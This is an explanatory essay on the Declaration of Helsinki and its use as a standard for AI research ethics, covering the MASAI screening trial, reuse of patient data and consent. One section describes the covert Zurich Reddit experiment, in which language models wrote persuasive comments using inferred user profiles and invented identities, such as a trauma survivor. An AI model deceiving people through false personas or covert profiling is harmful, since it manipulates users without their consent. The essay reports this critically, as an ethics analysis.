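# The Declaration of Helsinki as a model for AI research ethics and review

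## What the Declaration requires and where its authority comes from

The Declaration of Helsinki is a statement of ethical principles for medical research on people. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international confederation of doctors' associations, adopted it in Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it eight times since, most recently in October 2024. The current text has 37 paragraphs and covers research on living people and on "identifiable" tissue or data, meaning tissue or data that someone could trace back to a person. Its main requirements are that the importance of a study must outweigh the risks to participants, that participants must agree freely after learning what the study involves, and that an independent committee must approve the study before it starts. The Declaration is not itself a law, but regulators, journal editors and learned societies have written it into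 their own rules.

### From the Nuremberg Code to 1975

Physicians from 27 countries founded the World Medical Association (WMA) in Paris on 17 September 1947, according to its *About us* page, and 115 national medical associations now belong to it. A month earlier, judges in Nuremberg had given their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Their judgment included ten conditions for acceptable experiments on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code. The first made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". *Recovering the History of Informed Consent* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) points out that German government guidelines of 1931 already required consent after "appropriate information", but that doctors under the Nazi regime ignored them.

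The judges wrote the Nuremberg Code to decide a criminal case. *The WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (Freyer, Lipprandt and colleagues) describes the Declaration as the medical profession's first explicit attempt to set standards for its own research. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 1964* (1964) was less strict than the Code, and its rule on consent depended on the purpose of the research. If an experiment formed part of a patient's treatment, the doctor should obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology", so a doctor who thought the question would distress a patient did not have to ask it. If the purpose was purely scientific, the doctor could not proceed without the person's free consent. A guardian could consent for someone who was legally incompetent, which the Code had not provided for. The WMA also stressed that the document was "only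 a guide".

Much of what people now associate with the Declaration dates from the revision that the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted in Tokyo in 1975. The revised *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975) required researchers to set out each experiment in a protocol, the written plan of a study, and send it to an independent committee "for consideration, comment and guidance". It did not give the committee a veto. The WMA added approval "where appropriate" to the committee's role in 2000, and by 2013 the text required approval for every study before it began.

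The Tokyo text also extended the requirement of informed consent to all research on people, including research on patients under treatment. It made an exception when a doctor considered it essential not to ask a patient for consent and gave the reasons in the protocol for the committee to read. This exception was an early form of what regulators now call a waiver of consent.

The other lasting addition was the rule that concern for the research subject must always prevail over the interests of science and society. This is in some tension with an older rule, also in the 1975 text, that the importance of a study must be in proportion to its risk. Under the older rule, a very important study may impose more risk, but the newer rule limits how much risk its importance can justify. Both survive in the 2024 text, the older in paragraph 16 and the newer in paragraph 7. The Declaration has no formula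 for reconciling them, so in practice committees have to do it.

### The dispute over placebos

The two rules conflicted most visibly over placebos, the inert treatments that researchers give to a comparison group. The 1975 text required that every patient in a study, including those in the comparison group, receive the best proven treatment. In the 1990s researchers in Africa tested ways of preventing mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and gave some of the women a placebo. A trial published in 1994 had already shown that the drug zidovudine cut transmission by nearly 70%. *The Declaration of Helsinki in the bio-ethical literature* (Wiesing, 2022) reports that the researchers were looking for a simpler regimen because they considered the proven one too complex for clinics with few resources.

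Critics replied that a woman in a trial deserves the best proven treatment wherever she lives. Defenders argued that a comparison with a placebo would quickly show whether the simpler regimen worked, and that nobody in the trial lost treatment she would otherwise have had. The disagreement is about which baseline to use, because the placebo group was deprived compared with the best care in the world but not compared with the care available locally.

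In October 2000 the World Medical Association (WMA) sided with the critics and revised the Declaration. *The 2000 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki*, by Forster, Emanuel and Grady, ranks this revision as the most substantial since 1975. Paragraph 29 told researchers to test a new method against the best current one, and allowed a placebo where no proven method existed. Paragraph 30 promised every patient access, once the study ended, to the best methods it had identified. The WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004) reproduces the 2000 text with two later notes.

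The WMA soon loosened its restriction on placebos. In the announcement *WMA Clarifies Its Ethical Guidance On The Use Of Placebo-Controlled Trials*, it conceded that the new wording had "caused some problems with its interpretation", and in 2002 its General Assembly attached a note to paragraph 29. Public Citizen's *Letter Opposing Proposed Changes to Declaration of Helsinki* attributes the change to pressure from the drug industry and two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. The note allowed researchers to use a placebo despite a proven therapy if they had compelling methodological reasons, or if the condition was minor and the placebo group ran no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Because either condition was enough, a trial with a strong methodological reason faced no limit on the harm it could risk. In 2008 the WMA began requiring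 both a methodological reason and the absence of any risk of serious or irreversible harm.

Paragraph 30 got its own note in 2004, which required researchers to identify arrangements for access after the trial while planning it, and to describe them in the protocol so that the committee could consider them. This requirement was weaker than the guarantee of 2000. Such arrangements are now called post-trial provisions.

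### The 2024 text

Up to 2013, the WMA addressed the Declaration "primarily to physicians" and only encouraged others to adopt its principles. Wiesing lists this among the criticisms of the 2013 version, because other paragraphs already gave duties to ethics committees, sponsors, governments and editors. In the latest revision, paragraph 2 extends the principles to "all individuals, teams, and organizations involved in medical research", so they now cover a statistician or a software company that works on a medical study.

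The revisers also replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), which prints the old and new wording side by side with the drafting group's reasons, explains the change as a mark of respect for people's rights and agency. Several commenters wanted to widen "medical research" to "health research", or to include non-medical studies of human behaviour. The group declined, partly because health research is such a broad field. The Declaration therefore applies to researchers of any profession, but only if their research is medical.

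The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) arranges its rules by subject. Put in the order in which a research team meets them, they run as follows:

1. The researchers write a protocol that describes and justifies the study, including its aims, methods, risks, funding and conflicts of interest (paragraph 22).
2. They assess the foreseeable risks, burdens and benefits, and may go ahead only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants (paragraphs 16 to 18).
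3. A research ethics committee, which in the United States is usually an institutional review board (IRB), considers the protocol and must approve it before the research begins (paragraph 23).
4. The researchers register the study in a public database before they recruit the first participant (paragraph 35).
5. Each person who is able to consent decides freely whether to take part, after an explanation in plain language (paragraphs 25 and 26).
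6. While the study runs, the researchers monitor its risks, and the committee has the right to suspend it (paragraphs 17 and 23).
7. The researchers publish the results, including negative and inconclusive ones (paragraph 36).

### How the text acquires force

Researchers have to follow the Declaration when a body that controls something they need makes compliance a condition of getting it. The WMA's adoption of the Declaration does not by itself bind anyone.

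Journals control publication, and since 1975 the Declaration has included an instruction to editors to refuse reports of research that breaks its principles. Editors' organisations also support it. EASE's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2025) gives the European Association of Science Editors' endorsement of the 2024 version. Learned societies can make following the Declaration a condition of membership. Freyer and colleagues report that the German society for medical informatics, biometry and epidemiology requires its members to know the Declaration and act on it, although many of them are not doctors.

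A funder can make compliance with the Declaration a condition of a grant. Sedenberg and Hoffmann describe a similar requirement from 1966, when the US Surgeon General made Public Health Service grants conditional on prior ethical review and written evidence of consent. That directive was American policy and did not rest on the Declaration.

National law is the strongest source of the Declaration's authority, but its coverage is uneven. Freyer and colleagues credit the Declaration with a large influence on the European Union's regulation of clinical trials. They also find that professional law obliges physicians to submit medical research to a committee, while no comparable law covers all the other researchers whom the WMA now addresses in the new paragraph 2. For those researchers, the extension has only moral force until legislators act. Freyer and colleagues cite Switzerland's Human Research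 Act as an example of a statute that could provide the legal basis.

A regulator that gives the Declaration legal force can also withdraw it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to accept foreign drug trials conducted outside its permit system only if they followed the 1989 Declaration or the law of the host country, whichever protected people better. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), a final rule published on 28 April 2008 and effective from 27 October, replaced the Declaration with "good clinical practice", a standard for running and reporting trials that includes committee review and informed consent. The change did not affect trials conducted in the United States under an FDA permit, for which the agency had never required the Declaration.

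The FDA said it preferred good clinical practice to the Declaration because good clinical practice defined who was responsible for what and gave better assurance that the data were sound. The WMA could also change the Declaration at any time without consulting the US government. Some commenters answered that the regulation cited the 1989 version, so later revisions could not change US law. The FDA replied that citing an outdated version caused confusion, and that it could not adopt a newer version that conflicted with US law. Paragraph 29 of the 2000 version would have imposed a different test for trial design from the "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that Congress had prescribed, and paragraph 30 raised health policy questions outside the agency's mission.

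Some other commenters feared for people in poor countries, and others objected that the guidance on good clinical practice omitted conflicts of interest and the duty to publish. The FDA could cite other American rules on conflicts of interest and publication. On poor countries, it could say correctly that committee review and consent remained compulsory, but the requirements no longer included the promise of the best proven treatment for every patient. The break with the Declaration was also incomplete, because the international guideline on good clinical practice, which the FDA had adopted as guidance in 1997, opens its list of principles by requiring trials to follow ethical principles "that have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki".

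According to FDA's *Regulatory Information*, the rule for medical devices still referred to the 1983 Declaration after the drug rule had changed. According to FDA's *Acceptance of Data from Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices*, only foreign device studies that began on or after 21 February 2019 have had to follow good clinical practice. The European Union's 2001 directive on trials cited the 1996 version as an example of accepted principles but left it out of the operative articles. A legal reference to "the Declaration" may therefore mean a version that the WMA replaced decades ago, so anyone relying on it has to check the year.

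### Neighbouring documents

Four other documents often appear alongside the Declaration. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, states three general principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), whereas the Declaration gives researchers specific duties. The Common Rule is a US federal regulation, so it has the legal force the Declaration lacks, chiefly over research that the federal government funds. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes more detailed guidelines for health-related research, and an earlier edition, *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research involving Human Subjects*, called the Declaration the fundamental document in the field. The Declaration of Taipei, which the WMA adopted in 2016, covers health databases and biobanks, whose data and tissue researchers may use for years.

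The 2024 Declaration has no paragraph on AI, although the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* lists a Tel Aviv meeting on big data, machine learning and AI among the eight held to prepare the revision. Researchers and ethicists have nonetheless used the Declaration as the standard for clinical research on AI, as a guide for experiments that expose people to AI systems, and as a template for codes of conduct for AI researchers.

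## Risk, benefit and patient data in clinical research on AI

A trial that tests an AI system on patients is medical research, so the Declaration applies to it as it does to a drug trial. The importance of the objective must outweigh the risks (paragraph 16), which the researchers must assess beforehand and monitor throughout (paragraph 17). If the risks turn out to outweigh the potential benefits, or if the results become conclusive early, they must decide whether to continue, change or stop the trial (paragraph 18). They must also compare the new intervention with the best proven one, with narrow exceptions that came out of the placebo dispute (paragraph 33).

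MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is a good test case for these rules because its researchers published their safety limits as well as their results.

### Weighing risk in the Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up. Even two readers miss some cancers, which are then diagnosed before the next screening. These "interval cancers" generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial designed to find out whether AI could safely take over part of the reading and how this would affect the number of interval cancers.

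Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers enrolled nearly 106,000 women who came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. After each mammogram, a computer assigned the woman at random to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists always made the final decision about whether to call a woman back for further tests.

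Every woman had the same kind of mammogram, so the main risk was that a cancer would go unnoticed. About 92% of the women in the AI group scored 9 or less, so their mammograms had one reader instead of two. Another risk was overdiagnosis, finding and treating slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The potential benefits were better detection, which might help the participants, and a lighter workload, which would mainly help the health service.

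The researchers had some evidence before the trial that one reader might be enough. When earlier studies ran the same version of the program on old mammograms, 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening were in images that scored 10. The researchers' worst case was that detection in the AI group would fall to 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5, which would mean 80 fewer cancers found among 40,000 women. They could halt the trial if this happened. To reduce the risk, they let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and they sent images that the program failed to process back to standard reading.

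During the trial, the researchers monitored the share of women called back, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The formal safety check came after 80,000 women had enrolled. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the researchers did not yet have conclusive proof, which under paragraph 18 of the Declaration would also have required them to reconsider whether to continue the trial.

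That check came late, after the researchers had enrolled about three quarters of the eventual participants, so a halt would have spared only the last quarter. They scheduled it at 80,000 participants to have more than an 80% chance of ruling out the worst case. But by a standard calculation, about 17,000 women in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 3 per 1,000, so an earlier check seems to have been feasible. Paragraph 17 requires continuous monitoring but sets no standard for how soon a team must be able to detect harm.

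*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, on interval cancers, after two years of follow-up.

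| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 29% more with AI |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | significant (p = 0.031) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 12% fewer with AI, not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | no difference |
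| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44% fewer with AI |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still supports the researchers' main hypothesis, that screening with AI would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than screening with two radiologists. Their secondary hypothesis, that AI would do better on this measure, remains unproven.

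They chose that 20% by weighing interval cancers against workload, so it is in effect a numerical answer to the question in paragraph 16. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The Declaration gives no guidance on whether nearly halving the radiologists' work would justify that increase, and paragraph 7 forbids researchers to put the purposes of a study above the interests of the people in it. The extra cancers did not occur, but nobody knew that they wouldn't when the women enrolled.

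The evidence on overdiagnosis is fairly reassuring, though later rounds of screening will be a better test. Radiologists found 68 "in situ" cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the increase consisted of high-grade cancers and that the lowest grade did not increase.

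The control group easily satisfied paragraph 33, because European guidelines recommend two readers. The paragraph would be harder to satisfy in a country without enough staff for double reading. Researchers there would face the same question as in the old dispute over placebos, which is whether to compare the AI with the best care anywhere or with the care available locally. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a report on the ethical review of such studies, notes that the standard of care differs between clinics. It also describes a randomised trial in which an algorithm predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, three hours earlier than in the comparison group, yet mortality and time in hospital stayed the same. Accurate predictions alone therefore do not show that an AI system is better than existing care.

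Trials like MASAI are slow compared with software development. According to WHO, published AI research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months, while MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its main result. It tested version 1.7.0 of one program, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Strictly speaking, the favourable balance of risk and benefit applies only to that combination.

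### Consent in the trial

The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the trial and waived written informed consent. Invitation letters and text-message reminders mentioned the study and included a link to a website with details in Swedish and English. A woman who did not want to take part had to say so at her appointment and then received standard screening. Hernström and colleagues report that 172 of 106,106 women (0.16%) refused. Participants could also withdraw later and have their data removed.

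The approval met the Declaration's requirement of committee review, but the opt-out did not meet its rules on consent. Under paragraph 26, someone must make sure that each person has understood the information, then seek their agreement and document it, whereas an opt-out documents only refusals. The 2013 text, in force at the time, had the same requirement. The Declaration allows research without the participant's own consent on people who are unable to give it, and on stored data when asking is impracticable, but it has no exception for a low-risk trial on adults who can decide. A national authority's permission does not remove the consent requirement, because under paragraph 10 no national rule should reduce the Declaration's protections.

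The Swedish authority's decision is defensible. The women had the same examination they would have had otherwise, a radiologist always read the images, and a trial that includes almost everyone produces widely applicable results. Lång and colleagues list the small number of refusals among the study's strengths. But staff met every woman in person and could have asked for her consent, and the researchers considered a drop in detection possible and planned for it. The refusal rate is also weak evidence of agreement, because it does not distinguish women who were content to take part from women who never noticed the text message.

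### Training AI on patient records

Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can repeat the analysis with newer software. Paragraph 32 of the Declaration, in its 2024 form, covers such reuse. It requires researchers to get participants' consent to collect, process and store their identifiable or re-identifiable data, and for its "foreseeable secondary use". If researchers keep data for many uses over an indefinite period, they should also follow the Declaration of Taipei, and a research ethics committee must approve the database and monitor its use. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, researchers may study stored data only after a committee has approved the research.

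The Declaration does not define "impracticable". The CIOMS guidelines, which WHO quotes, are more precise. They allow a committee to waive consent for stored data if the research would not be feasible without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. When a study uses data on millions of patients, the first condition is nearly always met, so the committee's decision depends on the other two.

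Most medical AI learns from data that hospitals collected while treating patients, and the new paragraph is less clear than the old one about whether it covers such data. The 2013 version covered all medical research on identifiable data. The World Medical Association's drafting group rewrote it partly because of AI, but explained that the new text concerns data "from research participants" and not existing electronic health records. Patients arguably become participants when their records enter a training set, since paragraph 1 includes research using identifiable data and the sentence on impracticable consent refers to "stored data" of any origin. On this reading, the new paragraph still protects them. However, a developer could cite the drafting group's explanation to argue that existing health records are not covered.

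The best-known dispute over such data concerns DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, and the UK's National Health Service (NHS). In 2015 an NHS trust began to transfer identifiable patient records to DeepMind without the patients' explicit consent. Both parties claimed that consent was implied. According to WHO, no research ethics committee approved the project, and critics also questioned its scientific merit and objected to the commercial terms and to further uses of the data. WHO suggests that the two parties may have been willing to avoid review while the rules for AI research were still undefined.

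Implied consent is a sensible basis for sharing a record among the staff who treat a patient, because patients expect it, but not for research by a technology company, which few patients would expect. The Declaration's rules were also clearer than WHO's account of the period suggests. If the project was research, the 2013 text required either consent or a committee's approval to proceed without it, and DeepMind and the NHS had neither. In practice, however, a project's own organisers could decide whether to call it research.

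If the records had been anonymised, the project might not have needed review. WHO reports that the US Common Rule excludes research on de-identified health records, and that Switzerland and the European Union do not require committee oversight of research on anonymised data. India does require review for research with health data sets. The exemptions are usually justified on the grounds that data cannot harm people if nobody can trace the data to them, which holds only as long as the data stay untraceable.

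A case from New Zealand shows how that can fail. With a committee's approval, a researcher removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared it with researchers around the world. A later project found that X-rays of the same person could be linked. Anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could then have found that patient's images in the "anonymous" set. The discovery led to a request that the hosting platforms take the data down. The WMA (2019) had already warned, in a statement on AI in medical care, that algorithms can identify a person in a large data set from as few as three data points.

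WHO counts voice samples and genomes among the data that are identifying by nature. Yet it also describes a study in which researchers proposed to "anonymise" recordings of 25 adolescents with depression and related disorders before a company analysed their voices. The committee did ask whether the algorithm would retain anything that could identify the participants indirectly.

At a meeting in Washington, a commenter told the World Medical Association's drafting group that nearly all de-identified data are now re-identifiable, and suggested deleting the word "re-identifiable" from paragraph 32 as redundant. The group kept it as a warning to researchers. If the commenter was right, the paragraph covers most of the data that national laws exempt, and a team can comply with its country's law while breaching the Declaration.

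WHO would go further and have researchers avoid using data where there is a clear risk of re-identification and they cannot easily contact the people concerned. That would protect patients, but it could rule out many of the large, combined data sets that make medical AI less biased. WHO acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it.

### What WHO finds missing

WHO divides AI-related health research into three kinds, and the Declaration fits them unequally well:

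- **Research on AI tools** tests a system meant for use in health care, as MASAI did. If it involves patients, the Declaration applies in full. A study of software for health insurance or hospital administration may have no participants, and then committees are unlikely to review it even if the software is biased.
- **Research with data** uses AI to find patterns in large data sets. Whether the Declaration applies depends on whether someone could identify the people in the data.
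- **Research with AI tools** uses AI to do part of the researchers' own work, such as finding participants, generating artificial data or writing up results. The Declaration covers the study but has no rules about the tools.

Using chatbots to obtain consent is an example of the last kind. In one small, non-randomised study that WHO cites, the consent process took 44 minutes with a chatbot and 76 minutes in person, and nearly all participants passed a quiz on what they had learned. Under paragraph 26, a chatbot could help explain a trial, but a physician "or another qualified individual" must still seek the person's consent.

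It is also uncertain who counts as a participant. Developers pay large numbers of online "crowd workers" to label medical images. WHO follows an analysis by Kaushik and colleagues, which treats workers who only label data as doing a researcher's job and workers whose own behaviour is under study as participants. The distinction is harder to apply when a team collects information about its workers, anonymises it and analyses it in a separate study, because that study then needs no review.

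WHO's brief direct criticism of the 2024 Declaration is that it "does not yet fully consider" the digital environment and research conducted through digital tools. WHO finds the CIOMS guidelines similarly out of date on AI. It suggests, as one option, sorting AI studies by risk, as the EU's AI Act does for products, and giving the less risky ones a faster review, but it does not prescribe which studies committees should review.

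### Should the Declaration mention AI?

Some researchers think the WMA should have dealt with AI in the revision. Ribeiro Junior (2024) discussed the subject in *AI ethics in medical research*, published in *The Lancet* a month after the new text appeared. In *The Declaration of Helsinki Must Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Armitage (2025) criticises the lack of explicit provisions on AI and proposes principles to add. His concerns include data privacy and informed consent.

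New wording on consent would probably add little to the Declaration. WHO wants researchers to tell participants that AI plays a central role, which companies are involved, whether the data will train other models, and that it may be impossible to erase data from a generative model afterwards. Paragraph 26 of the Declaration already requires researchers to disclose methods, risks, conflicts of interest and "any other relevant aspects". A committee that understands AI can use that wording to require all of the disclosures WHO wants.

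The case for a change is stronger for post-trial provision. Paragraph 34 requires sponsors and researchers to arrange continued access for all participants who "still need" an intervention that the trial found beneficial and reasonably safe, unless a committee approves an exception. This suits a patient who needs more of a drug, but its meaning is less clear for a woman in MASAI, who will return for screening in about two years, when the hospital may have a newer version of the program or none. To provide AI screening to former participants, a hospital must pay for the software and, as Lång and colleagues point out, monitor its performance. The Declaration could at least specify whether access to an AI tool includes updates and monitoring, and for how long.

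The argument for leaving AI out of the Declaration is that it is, in the World Medical Association's words, a "high-level ethical principles document", and AI changes much faster than the Declaration is revised. Detailed rules have also caused trouble before. The 2000 paragraphs on placebos and post-trial access both needed explanatory notes within four years. Even WHO expects that AI may become so ordinary in health research that general guidance will absorb the special rules. This argument is convincing for most of the proposed additions, if another document supplies the detail.

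SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both published in 2020, are checklists for the protocols and published reports of trials that test AI. Researchers who follow them state, among other things, which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled the input data, how people worked with the algorithm's output and what errors it made. These details give an ethics committee much of the information it needs to apply paragraphs 16 to 18 of the Declaration. But the checklists are reporting standards, so a trial can follow them and still expose participants to too much risk or use their data without consent.

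The WMA's own statements do not fill the gap either. Its 2019 statement distinguishes "locked" systems from those that keep learning in use, which matters for any trial, but its recommendations concern medical care and contain no rules for research. A later WMA statement on AI also concerns medical care. The WMA's Declaration of Kigali, on medical technology, does say that doctors should test a technology only if the expected benefits justify the risks, but for research ethics it refers back to the Declaration of Helsinki.

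The WMA is now revising the Declaration of Taipei. HIFA's *The second streamed session of the workshop to revise the WMA's Declaration* (2025), a post on a health information forum, describes an expert meeting in December 2025. The meeting discussed the EU's AI Act and an American algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of illness. A new text could set rules for training AI on hospital records and for anonymised data that could later be re-identified. Paragraph 32 of the Declaration of Helsinki would apply those rules to medical research without needing any change. For now, paragraph 32 refers researchers to the 2016 version of the Declaration of Taipei. That version's only rule on anonymised data is that people must be told they may be unable to find out how their data are used or to withdraw them.

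## Consent and committee approval when people are tested with AI

Outside medicine, people can become part of an AI experiment without being invited or informed, and without a committee having reviewed the study. The Declaration covers only medical research, so it does not bind a political scientist who studies persuasion by chatbots or a company that tests a new model on its users. Applying its rules to them relies on an analogy. It is a fairly good one, because in both medical and AI experiments, participants bear the risk of a study that someone else designed, often for other people's benefit.

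### What the rules demand

Under paragraph 25, researchers may consult relatives or community representatives, but a participant who is able to consent must decide freely. Paragraph 26 lists what researchers must explain before asking for consent, including the aims, methods, possible risks, funding, incentives, protection of privacy and compensation for injury. Researchers must also tell participants that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without reprisal. If a participant depends on the researcher, as an employee or a student might, paragraph 27 requires someone outside that relationship to ask for consent.

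Paragraph 23 requires the research ethics committee to be independent enough to resist pressure from researchers and sponsors, and its members to be competent to judge the type of research they review. The committee must approve the protocol before the study begins and every later amendment. While the study runs, the committee has the right to monitor it, recommend changes, withdraw approval and suspend the work. For international studies, committees in both the sponsoring and the host countries must approve.

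These paragraphs don't allow experiments on adults who are capable of consenting if the experiments work only when participants don't know about them. Rules for social science often allow such experiments. The US Common Rule, for example, lets a committee waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. The best-known covert experiment with AI is of a kind that could be allowed under social science rules but not under the Declaration.

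### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used accounts there to post comments written by large language models. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told neither the users nor the moderators.

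Their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the model saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community aligned:** a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply, to match the forum's style.

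For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference. In the researchers' own analysis, 18% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic ones, 9% of community-aligned ones and 3% of comments by human users. That analysis covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers discarded posts that had since disappeared.

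Many of the comments used an invented identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded 1,532 of the comments and found a first-person claim to a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9% of them. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

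#### What the committee could do

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025) reports that a faculty ethics committee at the university reviewed the planned study in April 2024, as one of four on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers then broke the forum's rules and told users nothing until the experiment was over. Their summary nonetheless stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

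The university said that its committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), the committee has no power to reject a study. Its role was therefore advisory, like that of committees under the 1975 Declaration. The moderators told the forum that the researchers had switched from the value-based arguments in the original plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. Paragraph 23 would have required approval for that change.

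It is also unclear whether the university or the researchers were responsible for the study. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. Yet the university also formally warned the principal investigator. Even a binding decision by a university committee may be hard to enforce against someone who no longer works there.

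#### The researchers' defence

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reproduces the researchers' defence. They thought the forum was an ethical place to test persuasion because its users ask for arguments against their own views, and they said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that a realistic test needed unaware users because real manipulators don't announce themselves. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

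The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), sets out useful conditions for judging this defence. She would allow research without consent if it carries only everyday risks, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers would then have to tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school's administration before they study its pupils.

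The experiment was probably not low-risk. The university told the moderators that the risks, including trauma, were "minimal", but Hurst thinks a study is not low-risk if an AI poses as a trauma therapist. The researchers checked each comment, but this gave little protection because they allowed the false identities.

The Zurich researchers' claim that they had no other method is stronger, but only partly right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked to either a human or an AI persuader without being told which. All participants had consented, and an Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had approved the research. So people can agree to an experiment without knowing whether they are talking to an AI. They still know they are in an experiment, and the Zurich researchers were right that this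 may change how they behave. The covert design gained some realism, but it was not the only way to study the question.

The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand. If the moderators had refused, the researchers would have had to go elsewhere.

Hurst admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen the invented trauma. This is a good reason to give committees the right to monitor a study as well as approve it. About four in ten comments used a false identity, so anyone who read a few dozen in the first week would have noticed.

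#### The outcome

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The university at first declined to block publication, arguing that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers then decided not to publish and issued a fuller apology. The university's committee promised to review studies more strictly and to contact online communities beforehand, but the published statement did not mention a power to reject studies.

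The comments remain available because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their own analysis as exempt from committee review because the comments were not written by people and contained no personally identifiable information.

### A trial with consent

Informed consent is much easier to obtain when participants can know what researchers are testing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 adults with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants came to a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did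 not.

An institutional review board, Advarra, approved the protocol and every amendment. All participants gave written consent before any study procedure and had safety training before they started. The recruitment and consent materials explained that taking part was voluntary and that anyone who left would keep the pay for time already spent. Participants earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study, which gave them a reason to stay. They were still free to leave, and 25 either left early or missed too many sessions to count as completing the study.

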